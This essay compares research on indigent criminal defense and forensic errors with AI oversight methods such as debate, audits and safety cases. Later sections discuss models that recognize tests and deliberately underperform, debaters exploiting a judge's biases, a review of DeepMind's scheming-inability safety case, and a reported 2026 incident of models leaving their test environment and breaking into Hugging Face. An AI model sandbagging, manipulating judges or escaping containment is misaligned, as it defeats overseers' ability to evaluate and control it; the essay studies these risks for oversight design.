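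San Francisco is a harder test for the idea that pay explains the gap, because state bar guidelines say that appointed lawyers there should earn about as much as comparable public defenders, net of office costs. The local bar association, not a judge, picks the appointed lawyers in rotation from lists of those who meet its standards. When several people are arrested over the same incident, the public defender's office avoids representing more than one of them, because one may want to blame another. The rest usually get appointed lawyers. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* uses this to compare 7,164 defendants with others in the same case, who mostly faced the same police work and the same judge.

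People with a public defender were 6.4% less likely to be convicted than their co-defendants and 22% less likely to go to prison, and their prison terms were 10% shorter. They may also have been a little less likely to be held without bail, but the 1.8-point difference was only marginally significant.

Defendants were not randomly assigned to the public defender, who had about an hour before the hearing to read the police reports, talk to the defendants and pick one. The head of the office told Shem-Tov that it tried to take the person in the most trouble, while people at the bar association suspected it of taking the easiest case to win. The records supported neither account, since age, race, criminal history and the seriousness of the charges did not predict who got the public defender. The comparison may understate the benefit of having a public defender, because one who gets evidence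 thrown out can also help the co-defendants.

Low pay and judges' favoritism are unlikely to explain much of the gap in San Francisco. Years in practice are also unlikely to explain it, because the typical appointed lawyer had practiced for 22 years and the typical public defender for six. But the public defenders had handled far more of the cases in the data and had gone to higher-ranked law schools. They could also ask colleagues for advice, use the office's checklists and hand a case to someone more senior as the case progressed. When Shem-Tov adjusted for the lawyers' characteristics, almost all of the effect on convictions disappeared, but the effect on prison terms hardly changed. The adjustment made both estimates too imprecise to show how much of the effect came from the lawyers and how much from the office. Either explanation fits Galanter's idea of the repeat player.

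Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced average sentences by 31% in Philadelphia, 16% in the federal courts (on Anderson and Heaton's reading of Iyengar's figures) and 10% in San Francisco. The effect was smallest where appointed lawyers were treated best, as one would expect if money and independence both matter. But the three court systems are very different, and the Philadelphia figure covers only murder cases, in which a lawyer may have more to do, so these results cannot prove that both matter.

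### The amount of pay and the form of pay

The best test of incentives would change how lawyers are paid but keep their average pay the same. North Carolina came close in 2017, when it required six counties to pay appointed lawyers a flat fee per case instead of an hourly rate. The state based the fees on the average hours for each type of case, so expected pay stayed about the same. Lee (2021), in *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, compared the change in these counties with the change in counties that kept hourly pay. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected the whole state.

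Under flat fees, defendants became 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to be incarcerated. Each increase was just under 5 percentage points, which implies that incarceration rose from roughly 13% to 17% of cases. Lawyers reported 11% fewer hours, finished cases 25% sooner, and became 36% more likely to close a case on the day they first met the client. The mix of lawyers did not change much, which suggests that the same lawyers were doing less work.

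Only six counties switched, and something else might have happened in them at the same time. Lee checked this by picking groups of six counties at random and treating them as if they had switched. The real effects still stood out from the simulated ones.

Lee's result supports the independence view's case against flat fees, since outcomes got worse without a cut in average pay. But if a lawyer's time counts as a resource, the result is also some of the best evidence that resources matter, because the lawyers spent less time and their clients did worse.

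Higher plea rates were associated with worse results for clients in North Carolina but better ones in Philadelphia. In both places, and in the federal courts, lawyers did more of what their fees rewarded. Philadelphia paid appointed lawyers extra for days in court, and they tried cases they probably should have settled. Federal panel lawyers were paid by the hour and took about 10% longer than public defenders to finish a case, even when it ended in a plea. North Carolina paid a flat fee however long a case lasted, and more cases ended on the first day. A plea rate is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a lawyer's work unless one also knows what the clients got in return for their pleas.

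Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017), in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, compared the same lawyers' paid and publicly assigned work in Bexar County, Texas, which includes San Antonio. Private lawyers there take turns representing poor defendants and otherwise work for clients who hire them. Between 2005 and 2013, defendants with assigned lawyers were 50% more likely to be convicted than those who hired their own, and those convicted received sentences 11% longer.

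About half of this gap reflected differences in the clients and charges. Worse lawyers signing up for assigned work explained at most 37% of it. The rest came from the same lawyer, in the same year, doing worse for assigned clients than for paying ones. Poor clients cannot choose their lawyer, but those assigned a lawyer like the ones similar clients hire did not do much better. Agan and colleagues suspect that lawyers put less effort into assigned cases. Lawyers finished these cases 13% faster, and in a 2010 survey they reported fewer hours, hearings and motions for assigned clients. Poor clients' cases may also have been weaker in ways that the records miss, although several checks suggested that this played only a small role.

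The county's fees gave lawyers a reason to hurry. In the paper's example, a guilty plea could bring an assigned lawyer a flat $500, which covers two and a half hours at the typical private rate of $200. Without a plea, the lawyer generally had to bill by the hour at a lower rate, and a judge could cut the bill or refuse it. In 2009 the county began offering a flat fee for dismissals as well, and outcomes improved slightly. This evidence is only suggestive, but it makes sense because lawyers no longer needed a plea to be sure of getting paid. So a flat fee may do less harm when the alternative is an hourly rate that judges can withhold. In the version published in 2021, Agan and colleagues concluded that reformers should focus on lawyers' incentives.

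Comparisons between places that chose different systems are harder to interpret. The Wren Collective, which wants California to ban flat-fee defense contracts, points out that eight of the ten counties with the state's highest incarceration rates use them. But those counties also spend 159% more on prosecution than on public defense, about double the statewide disparity. Their high incarceration rates could be due to the flat fees, the low defense budgets, or the local attitudes behind both.

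The main evidence against blaming flat fees for worse outcomes comes from South Carolina. In November 2012 the state replaced hourly pay for private lawyers in indigent cases with a flat $900 per case, about $100 more than the previous average payment. *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense* (Schwall 2017) found that lawyers then reported 48% fewer hours. Some of that drop may be because lawyers stopped padding their bills, since exaggerating hours gains them nothing under a flat fee. But they also went to court less often and spent about 30% less time there when they did, and court appearances are harder to fake. Yet there was no clear change in guilty pleas, reduced charges or sentence length. Sentences were about 10% shorter, but that difference is well within the range of chance.

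Schwall's data do not quite establish that lawyers can halve their hours without hurting anyone, which would mean that much of their earlier work was useless. The court records covered ten of the state's 46 counties. They also did not separate private lawyers paid by the state from those hired by clients, and this mixing would dilute any effect. Taken at face value, the margin of error for guilty pleas allows an increase of up to about 2.6 points, less than the 4.7-point rise in convictions that Lee found. But if the state was paying in only half of the private-lawyer cases, the limit would be about 5 points, and the two results would be compatible.

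South Carolina also changed how it chose defense lawyers. Under the old system, nearly every lawyer in the state had to join a list, and courts assigned cases at random. Under the new one, lawyers applied for one-year contracts, and the state's defense commission could drop those who performed badly. The commission may have picked better lawyers, and the prospect of another contract gave them a reason to do good work. In Schwall's model of plea bargaining, this could offset the temptation to rush.

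Like South Carolina's lawyers, Philadelphia's appointed lawyers wanted to be hired again. But they had to please judges with crowded calendars, while South Carolina's had to please an agency whose job was to provide a defense.

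## Whether the defense catches mistaken expert evidence

Shorter sentences and acquittals do not show how often lawyers catch mistakes in the state's evidence. The plea deals that helped many defendants in Philadelphia, for example, could have left a laboratory's error undiscovered. To measure how often lawyers catch errors, a researcher has to know which evidence was wrong, and ordinary court records almost never show that.

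DNA testing cleared one unusual group of convicted people. Most of them had gone to prison for rape in the 1980s, before such tests were common, and someone had kept a sample that a laboratory could test years later. Researchers could then read the trial transcripts to see what the state's experts had told the jury and whether anyone had objected. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, did this for 137 trials.

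### Mistaken testimony in 137 trials

The most common mistake occurred in the case of Gary Dotson, the first convicted person in the United States whom DNA testing cleared. Before DNA testing, laboratories relied on serology, which identifies blood-group substances in body fluids. When Illinois tried Dotson for rape in 1979, the state's analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. The analyst did not mention that the woman was also type B. The sample contained her fluids too, so all the type B material could have come from her and masked the man's type. Any man could have left the semen, so the correct figure was 100%. The woman later said that she had made up the accusation, and in 1988 a DNA test excluded Dotson.

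Garrett and Neufeld counted testimony as invalid if the analyst's conclusion misstated the data or had no data to support it. By that standard, prosecution analysts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials, or 60%. This testimony came from 72 analysts working in 25 states, so a few bad analysts cannot account for it. The table leaves out four rarely used techniques, and some trials appear in more than one row.

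| Type of evidence | Trials | Trials with invalid testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Serology | 100 | 57 |
| Hair comparison | 65 | 25 |
| Fingerprints | 13 | 1 |
| DNA | 11 | 3 |
| Bite marks | 6 | 4 |
| Soil | 6 | 0 |

In 48 trials, an analyst presented an uninformative result as incriminating, as in Dotson's case. In 23, an analyst explained away a result that pointed to innocence. In 13, an analyst got a statistic wrong, sometimes in a way that a careful listener could have caught without scientific training. Several analysts halved the share of the population with a certain blood type because only men produce semen. But the share is the same among men as among women, so there was no reason to halve it.

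Neither author is neutral. Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which helped clear many of these people, and Garrett had worked on lawsuits for four of them. But outside scientists reviewed their categories, and Garrett and Neufeld put the transcripts online for anyone to check. They do not claim that the invalid testimony caused the convictions, because prosecutors nearly always had other evidence.

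### When the defense did catch the mistake

Defense experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials. In at least 63 of the 82 trials with invalid testimony, then, the jury heard a mistaken expert for the state and no expert for the defense. Defense lawyers rarely cross-examined the state's analysts about the invalid parts. Garrett and Neufeld found nothing invalid in the testimony of the 19 defense experts, who often pointed out the state's errors.

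One of them was Echols Hansbarger, who testified for Gerald Davis in West Virginia in 1986. The state's analyst, Fred Zain, had found type A material in the crime-scene sample, although Davis and the victim were both type O. This should have ruled Davis out. Zain told the jury that bacteria could produce such a result, and that Davis belonged to the roughly 7% of the state's population who could have committed the crime. Hansbarger, who received $100, called it "an absolute medical certainty" that the semen was not Davis's. He added that he would not keep his own job for long if he dismissed such mismatches as false results.

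The jury convicted Davis anyway. In 1988 the state's highest court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the scientific evidence did not conclusively prove him innocent. Five years later, investigators from a laboratory accreditation board found no satisfactory basis for Zain's theory about bacteria, and DNA testing eventually cleared Davis.

Davis's defense found the error and explained it in court for very little money. But the jurors had to choose between two experts on a question they could not answer themselves, and other evidence may also have swayed them.

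Some lawyers spotted mistakes without an expert's help but failed to get them corrected. Perry Mitchell's lawyer asked why a blood-type statistic should differ between men and women, and the analyst replied that there was a difference "in regard to semen." Glen Woodall's lawyer asked the judge to exclude a chart in which Zain had halved a figure in the same way, but the judge left it to the jury. At Drew Whitley's trial, the prosecutor told jurors that the state's hair analyst had no doubt the hairs were Whitley's, although she had testified that she could not say so. The defense objected. The judge, who had asked her that himself, told the jurors that he remembered her saying no but that they should rely on their own memories.

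Since December 2023, a federal rule has made it harder for judges to pass such questions on. According to TalksOnLaw's *Injustice by Forensics* (2021), whose web page covers later legal changes, the side offering an expert must now show that the expert's opinion probably reflects a reliable use of the method in that case. A federal judge applying this rule to a chart like Zain's would have to rule on the arithmetic. According to the same page, the two sides in civil lawsuits routinely exchange expert reports and question each other's experts before trial, but criminal defendants get much less warning.

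An overseer can correct an error only by finding it and then persuading whoever makes the decision. Suppose a defense team has a 63% chance of finding a flaw and, if it finds one, a one-in-three chance of convincing the jury. The chance of a correction is then 21%. Spending more on the search could raise that to 33% at most, unless the money also helps the team persuade the jury.

### The missing successes

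Each of the 137 trials ended with the conviction of an innocent person. The sample therefore excludes any case in which a defense expert exposed a bad test and the jury acquitted or the prosecutor dropped the case. Defense experts testified in only 14% of the trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it could occur whether experts make no difference or prevent most wrongful convictions.

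To see why, imagine 1,000 innocent defendants who face invalid testimony, and suppose that juries convict 80% of those who have no expert. If 140 defendants have experts who make no difference, juries convict 112 of them and 688 of the other 860. Experts then appear in 112 of 800 wrongful convictions, or 14%. Suppose instead that 500 defendants have experts, who cut their conviction rate to 13%. Juries then convict 65 of them and 400 of the other 500, so experts again appear in 14% of wrongful convictions.

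Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing how often similar defendants had experts in trials that ended well. Garrett and Neufeld point out that nobody systematically collects forensic testimony from ordinary cases, which is also why they draw no conclusion about how common invalid testimony is. Their sample is also unusual because 93% of the trials involved a sexual assault, and most criminal cases never reach trial.

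Experts sometimes succeed even after a conviction. Harold Levy's blog post *April 14* (2026) gives an example, reproducing parts of a report by the National Registry of Exonerations, a university-run database of people cleared after a conviction. Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after prosecutors charged her with taking drugs to induce an abortion. At a later hearing, testimony indicated that nobody could tell whether there had been signs of life after the birth, and an addiction specialist found no evidence that anything Frazier did had caused a stillbirth. A judge threw out the conviction in 2021.

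### The right to an expert

Poor defendants usually have to ask a court to pay for an expert. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the defendant was charged with first-degree murder and shooting with intent to kill. He behaved so strangely at his arraignment that the judge, unprompted, ordered a psychiatric examination. The psychiatrist found him unfit for trial. Six weeks later the state hospital considered him fit as long as he stayed sedated with an antipsychotic drug, and the case went ahead. But Oklahoma would not provide a psychiatrist to help him argue that he had been insane at the time of the crime.

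The Court reversed his conviction by eight votes to one. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the risk of error about sanity was "extremely high" if the defense had no psychiatrist to examine the defendant, testify and help prepare the cross-examination of the state's witnesses (Los Angeles Times, 1985). So the Court expected the expert both to testify and to help the lawyer check the state's evidence.

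Poor defendants are entitled to the "basic tools" of an adequate defense, but the U.S. Supreme Court has not required states to buy them everything a richer defendant could afford. To get a state-funded psychiatrist, a defendant must first make a "preliminary showing" that sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial.

Courts have continued to refuse money for experts. Groendyke (2012), in a law review article also titled *Ake v. Oklahoma*, blames later legislation, the vagueness of the decision and the Supreme Court's unwillingness to explain what the preliminary showing requires. This requirement is especially hard to meet for forensic evidence. Anyone in the courtroom could see that Ake was behaving oddly, but a misread blood test looks just like a sound one, so a lawyer may need an expert's help to explain why the court should pay for an expert.

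The decision also leaves unclear which experts it covers. Most courts have extended it beyond psychiatry, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question. This matters when a prisoner asks a federal court to overturn a state conviction, because the federal court will generally defer to the state court's ruling unless that ruling violated clearly established law. In *David Tiffany v. Robert Legrand*, a federal appeals court let a refusal of funds stand for this reason. Temple Law School's *The “Unclear” Right to Expert Assistance* (2023) describes a similar ruling by another federal appeals court, which considered the right unclear except for mental health experts.

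Even defendants who qualify may not get an expert who works for them. Giannelli (2004) lists disputes that followed the decision, including whether the expert may be neutral, whether the defense can ask for money without the prosecutor in the room, and whether the prosecutor can call an expert whom the defense consulted but chose not to use. *Defendants' Rights*, a note in a psychiatry and law journal, describes an Arkansas case in which the trial court refused to pay for an independent psychiatrist for the sentencing stage. A federal appeals court held that the help of a doctor who had testified at the defense's request was enough.

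Courts have a financial reason to be cautious about funding defense experts. Giannelli warns that costs would soar under a lax standard. When Garrett and Neufeld wrote in 2009, most states still did not routinely fund forensic experts for poor defendants.

### Guilty pleas before the test results

A right to an expert does little for someone who pleads guilty before anyone has examined the evidence. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing illegal drugs before laboratory results showed that the substances they were carrying were not illegal drugs. The prosecutor's conviction integrity unit, which re-examines old convictions, discovered the pattern, and the defendants were exonerated over the four years ending in 2016. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives their number as nearly 200, but the passage Levy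 reproduces from the next year's report gives it as nearly 140.

These defendants needed time for the laboratory results to arrive, not a better expert. The state was already paying for the right test, and its results were correct. But a person in jail who is offered a short sentence may get home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for the results. The lawyer who arranged such a plea would look successful if judged only by sentence length, even though the client had committed no drug crime. A rule against accepting drug pleas before the results arrive would probably have helped these defendants more than money for defense experts.

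The mistakes were discovered only because the laboratory finished its tests after the convictions. If a guilty plea also ends the testing, this kind of error may never be discovered.

In other cases the laboratory has the sample but cannot interpret it. Lydell Grant went to prison on eyewitness testimony after a DNA test had come back inconclusive. As TalksOnLaw recounts, probabilistic genotyping later helped to clear him. This technique uses software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. His original lawyer could not have got that answer from the inconclusive test just by working harder.

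But such software also gives the defense something new to check, because its answer depends on statistical assumptions and on how the programmers implemented them. A lawyer who suspects a mistake needs both access to the program and an expert who can understand it.

### What exoneration records add

The Registry covers many cases without DNA evidence. Of the 147 exonerations it had recorded for 2024 when it published its report, 48 (33%) involved an inadequate legal defense and 42 (29%) involved false or misleading forensic evidence. For 2025, the number of forensic cases fell slightly to 39, but their share rose to 40%, according to the figures in *April 14*. The share rose because the Registry had found only 97 exonerations for 2025 by early April 2026, so the increase does not mean that forensic errors became more common. That total will grow as the Registry learns of more exonerations.

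The figure for inadequate defense is probably too low. In the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*, the category covers only lawyers whose work was "obviously and grossly inadequate," and only where the Registry has evidence of it. Guilty pleas in Harris County account for more than a fifth of the 639 drug exonerations in the Registry's 2024 report. Yet only 4% of drug possession exonerations through 2023 involved an inadequate defense, compared with 35% of murder exonerations, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV, 2024). The Registry therefore cannot have counted most of the Harris County lawyers as inadequate, although their clients pleaded guilty to crimes that had not happened.

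The National Institute of Justice, the U.S. Justice Department's research agency, looked at 133 wrongful convictions from the Registry in which forensic science was a factor. Only 15 of them also involved an inadequate defense. The defense was not necessarily well equipped in the other 118, because a lawyer can do competent work by ordinary standards, never consult an expert, and miss the error.

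Many defense lawyers also never saw the evidence they needed. In 95 of the 147 exonerations from 2024, officials had failed to disclose evidence that favored the accused, although *Brady v. Maryland* had required them to do so since 1963. Garrett and Neufeld found 13 cases in which forensic evidence or analysis stayed hidden until after the trial, so the defense could not have asked its own expert to reinterpret it in time.

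The people who eventually find these errors are often specialists. Innocence organizations or prosecutors' conviction integrity units took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations (63%). They have experience with wrongful convictions and can spend far longer on a case than most trial lawyers. The prosecutors' units can also open the state's files. Nobody knows how many of the 93 people would have been exonerated without this help.

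Correction usually comes very late. The people exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. In Pennsylvania, Subramanyam Vedam's legal team found mistakes in a state expert's analysis of a murder victim's bullet wounds, along with evidence that undermined a key witness. By the time a court cleared him in October 2025, Vedam had been in prison for more than 40 years.

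## How far the courtroom evidence applies to AI oversight

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems and compared it to legal argument. In trials, too, experts explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. They thought that understanding better when courts find the truth would help people design better debates. But the overseer's job in a debate differs from its job in criminal defense, so some of the evidence from courts applies better than the rest.

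### Who plays which part

In a debate, two AI systems act as the opposing lawyers and the overseer acts as the judge. In Irving and colleagues' version, each debater gives its own answer to a question. The two then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Unlike lawyers, the debaters can choose what to argue and can even agree, so neither has to defend something false. Many experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether it can win.

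In an audit, the developer makes a claim, as a prosecutor does, and the auditor tests it, as a defense lawyer does. The claim is often a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is less clear who the judge is. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a regulator sometimes both reviews the argument and makes the decision. Where no regulator is involved, the company decides for itself. In courtroom terms, the defense lawyer gives the verdict in the first case and the prosecutor gives it in the second.

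*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes something closer to a trial. Outside experts would write a "risk case" about how the system could cause a catastrophe, the two sides would ideally respond to each other several times, and evaluators would consider both cases before deciding. At least as much expert effort should go into the risk case as into the safety case, similar to the ABA's demand for parity between defense and prosecution. The developer has the prosecutor's job because it has to prove its claim, although the paper's description of the process as putting AI systems "on trial" makes the developer sound like the defendant's lawyer.

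### Two kinds of gap

The studies of defense lawyers compare defendants with better and worse lawyers in the same courts. They measure a gap between opponents, which AI debate is designed to avoid. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may get away with lies its opponent can't refute, so they would use the same model for both sides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) contrasts this setup with American criminal cases, where the prosecution has more resources.

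Debate still leaves a gap between the judge and both debaters, and the defense studies provide little evidence about that gap. A better defense lawyer helps guilty and innocent clients alike. Making both debaters better gives neither an advantage, so it helps the judge only if skill is more useful for defending the truth than for defending a lie. If a skilled debater could refute a true claim as convincingly as a false one, a judge who couldn't tell the difference would be right half the time, however skilled the debaters were. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the opposite assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Philadelphia's 62% reduction in life sentences is no evidence for or against it.

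Experiments with AI systems show why the two gaps need separate study. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as an AI adviser arguing for one answer with no opponent became more persuasive.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and varied only the judge. The judges chose between two statements about little-known technologies, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still not far above guessing. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setup, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop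 could be due to chance. Evenly matched debaters therefore don't guarantee a good verdict. The nearest courtroom parallel is Gerald Davis's trial, where the defense expert correctly explained the laboratory's error and the jury still convicted him.

A gap in ability between the judge and an honest critic can even be useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. This helped the judge in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections as if they were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense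 that a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

The defense studies apply more directly to audits, because an auditor and a developer are opponents with different budgets. Debate can have a similar problem if honest arguments take more computing power than dishonest ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this problem mathematically.

### Borrowing the rules of evidence

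Courts also help jurors by limiting what they hear. Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is generally admissible, but a court may exclude it if the danger of misleading or confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value. Other rules restrict particular kinds of evidence, such as secondhand statements and evidence of a person's character used to show that they acted in keeping with it. A forum post, *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, suggests building similar rules into AI debates. Developers could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

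One commenter doubted that the rules of evidence had evolved to find the truth, since they might serve the legal system's other purposes and the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence misleads. The author replied that truth is the rules' stated goal, that most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for flaws in human reasoning, and that the legal system mostly pursues its other goals outside the rules of evidence, such as through time limits on bringing a case. The author conceded that a few rules, such as the one protecting conversations between lawyers and clients, keep out the truth for other reasons, but added that courts interpret these narrowly.

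This answers questions about the rules' purpose better than questions about their accuracy, because lawmakers who want the truth can still misjudge what misleads a jury. Courts can also apply good rules badly, as when the judge at Glen Woodall's trial let jurors see a chart with a basic statistical mistake. And rules that correct for human jurors' weaknesses may not suit an AI judge with different ones.

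A mediator may also need the expertise that the judge lacks to decide whether an argument is misleading. The best courtroom rules to borrow are therefore probably those that a mediator can apply without understanding the subject. A ban on secondhand statements, for example, could become a requirement that debaters quote their sources instead of describing them.

### Burden of proof

A defense lawyer can win by raising a reasonable doubt, but a developer can release a model despite an auditor's doubts unless a law or the company's own policy makes the release depend on the audit. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the office has to decide to act, whereas a court must acquit if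 the prosecution fails to prove its case.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what an auditor can do when the developer has to make the argument. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the argument for three months, with little help from the company. They pointed to two accidents that caused great damage without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These accidents were enough to show that DeepMind hadn't established its premise about stealth.

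DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Only the CrowdStrike accident meets that threshold. More seriously, the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research. An auditor is worse off than a defense lawyer if no decision depends on whether the argument succeeds.

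A judge in an AI debate can be better off than one in court, because the people who design the debate choose who bears the burden of proof. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that, as a last resort, judges could decide only when one side has positively proved its point. This would leave more questions unanswered but make the judge harder to fool.

### Power to demand information

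Prosecutors have to disclose evidence that favors the accused, although they often fail to. Private auditors like METR depend largely on what companies agree to show them, which puts them in a worse position than defense lawyers.

Under the AI Act, EU regulators can require a company to provide documents and fine it for incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. They can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests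 for information*. The office prefers to start with less formal "technical compliance dialogues." Its powers could put it in a better position than a defense lawyer, but it still has to know what to ask for.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving debaters even better access to each other by letting each one see the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Opposing lawyers have no such access, so the judge in such a debate would have better-informed advocates than any court does, but would still have to understand what they said.

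### Systems that react to being tested

DNA tests could clear people many years after their trials because a blood sample doesn't change when a laboratory tests it. An AI model, however, may recognize a test and behave differently, which makes the auditor's position worse even if everyone at the company is honest. This is a particular problem for safety cases like DeepMind's, which rely on the model failing certain tasks, because a model that failed on purpose could look just like one that lacked the ability.

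With enough access, auditors can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time. This gives them one advantage over lawyers, who can't erase a witness's memory and repeat the cross-examination.

The AI system being tested also keeps changing. A court rules on past events, but a safety case has to remain true while people use the model and, in some cases, its successors. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument noted that a model's awareness of its own situation makes it more useful as well as potentially more dangerous. Developers are therefore working to add some of the abilities that models must lack for the argument to hold, so auditors will have to keep repeating their work.

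Debaters can also adapt to the judge. According to the forum post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, skilled debaters will exploit any difference between what is true and what persuades a biased judge. Lawyers do this too, but they usually face a new jury in each trial. An AI system can train on a huge number of debates with the same judge, which gives it a much better chance of finding that judge's weaknesses.

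### Size of the gap

The lawyers on both sides of a criminal case have similar legal training. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers were short of time and money, but they were capable of doing another few hundred hours of work. AI auditors can face much larger differences in resources. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The DeepMind review took about four person-months, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case covered use of the model throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. These differences make an auditor's position worse, though four person-months were enough to find a serious weakness in an argument that DeepMind had published in full.

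The court studies provide no evidence about capability gaps larger than those between people. AI experiments have so far had to imitate such gaps. In some, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, which creates a difference in knowledge but not necessarily in reasoning or persuasion. Carro and colleagues instead chose debaters that scored higher than the AI judges on standard tests.

A larger gap in ability between the judge and the debaters doesn't always make a debate harder to judge. Irving and colleagues point out that a novice can tell who won a game of Go between two superhuman players just by comparing the final scores. Human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments also benefited more than most of the AI judges, including some that were closer to the debaters in ability, although the humans had more room to improve. But if a debate ends with a claim that the judge can't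 evaluate, more capable debaters could easily make the judge's position worse.

### Whether errors come to light

Courts occasionally learn that a verdict was wrong, partly because innocent prisoners have a strong reason to keep looking for evidence. If an auditor wrongly approves a model, perhaps nobody will have a similar reason to reopen the question. The missed flaw may also never cause visible harm, which would leave the auditor with no sign of the mistake. If a company withholds a model because of a false alarm, it may be impossible to show that the model would have been safe.

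Even when something goes wrong, the overseer may find out late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with incident reporting. These measures should help, but auditors are still worse off than courts if the first clear evidence of a mistake is a catastrophe, because a wrongly convicted person may still be alive to benefit from a correction 13 years later.

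Debate researchers can choose questions with known answers and count the judge's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles. In the three combinations where debate helped, judges became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer, with little change in how often they rejected a right one. Nobody can measure both kinds of error this precisely for criminal trials. But people most need debate for questions whose answers they don't know and can't check. On those questions, a judge's mistakes may be even harder to discover than a jury's.

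## When a debate procedure can make up for a resource gap

The case for relying on good procedure rather than equal resources has mathematical support in AI debate that it lacks in law. Computer scientists have proved theorems about when a judge can trust the result of a debate between AI systems far more powerful than the judge. Each theorem specifies how much computing power the judge and the debaters have, so the theorems show which resource gaps good rules can make up for.

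### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues describe two AI systems debating where someone should go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warm. The Alaska debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Only one debater can win, and developers would train both to win.

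Each reply in a debate has to answer the previous statement, so the debaters follow a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything relevant. The judge rules only on the claim at the end of that path. If both debaters made the best available argument every time, this ruling is good evidence of what the judge would have concluded from the whole tree.

The method is easier to see with a question that has an exact answer, such as how many primes there are below a very large number. One debater gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent identifies a half with a wrong count, the first debater splits that half in the same way, and so on until one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. For numbers up to 100 binary digits long,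 this takes about 100 rounds, while a judge who counted the primes directly would have to test about 10^30 numbers.

The last claim may still be hard to judge. In a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, the final dispute might be whether one statement follows from three others, all written in terms the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues think a judge with basic mathematical knowledge could settle some disputes like this by logic alone, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about this and leave the question to experiments.

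### What a judge can decide if the debaters play perfectly

Complexity theory classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size n, such as n³. For n = 100, a method with n³ steps takes a million steps, while an exponential method with 2^n steps takes about 10^30, far more than any computer can run.

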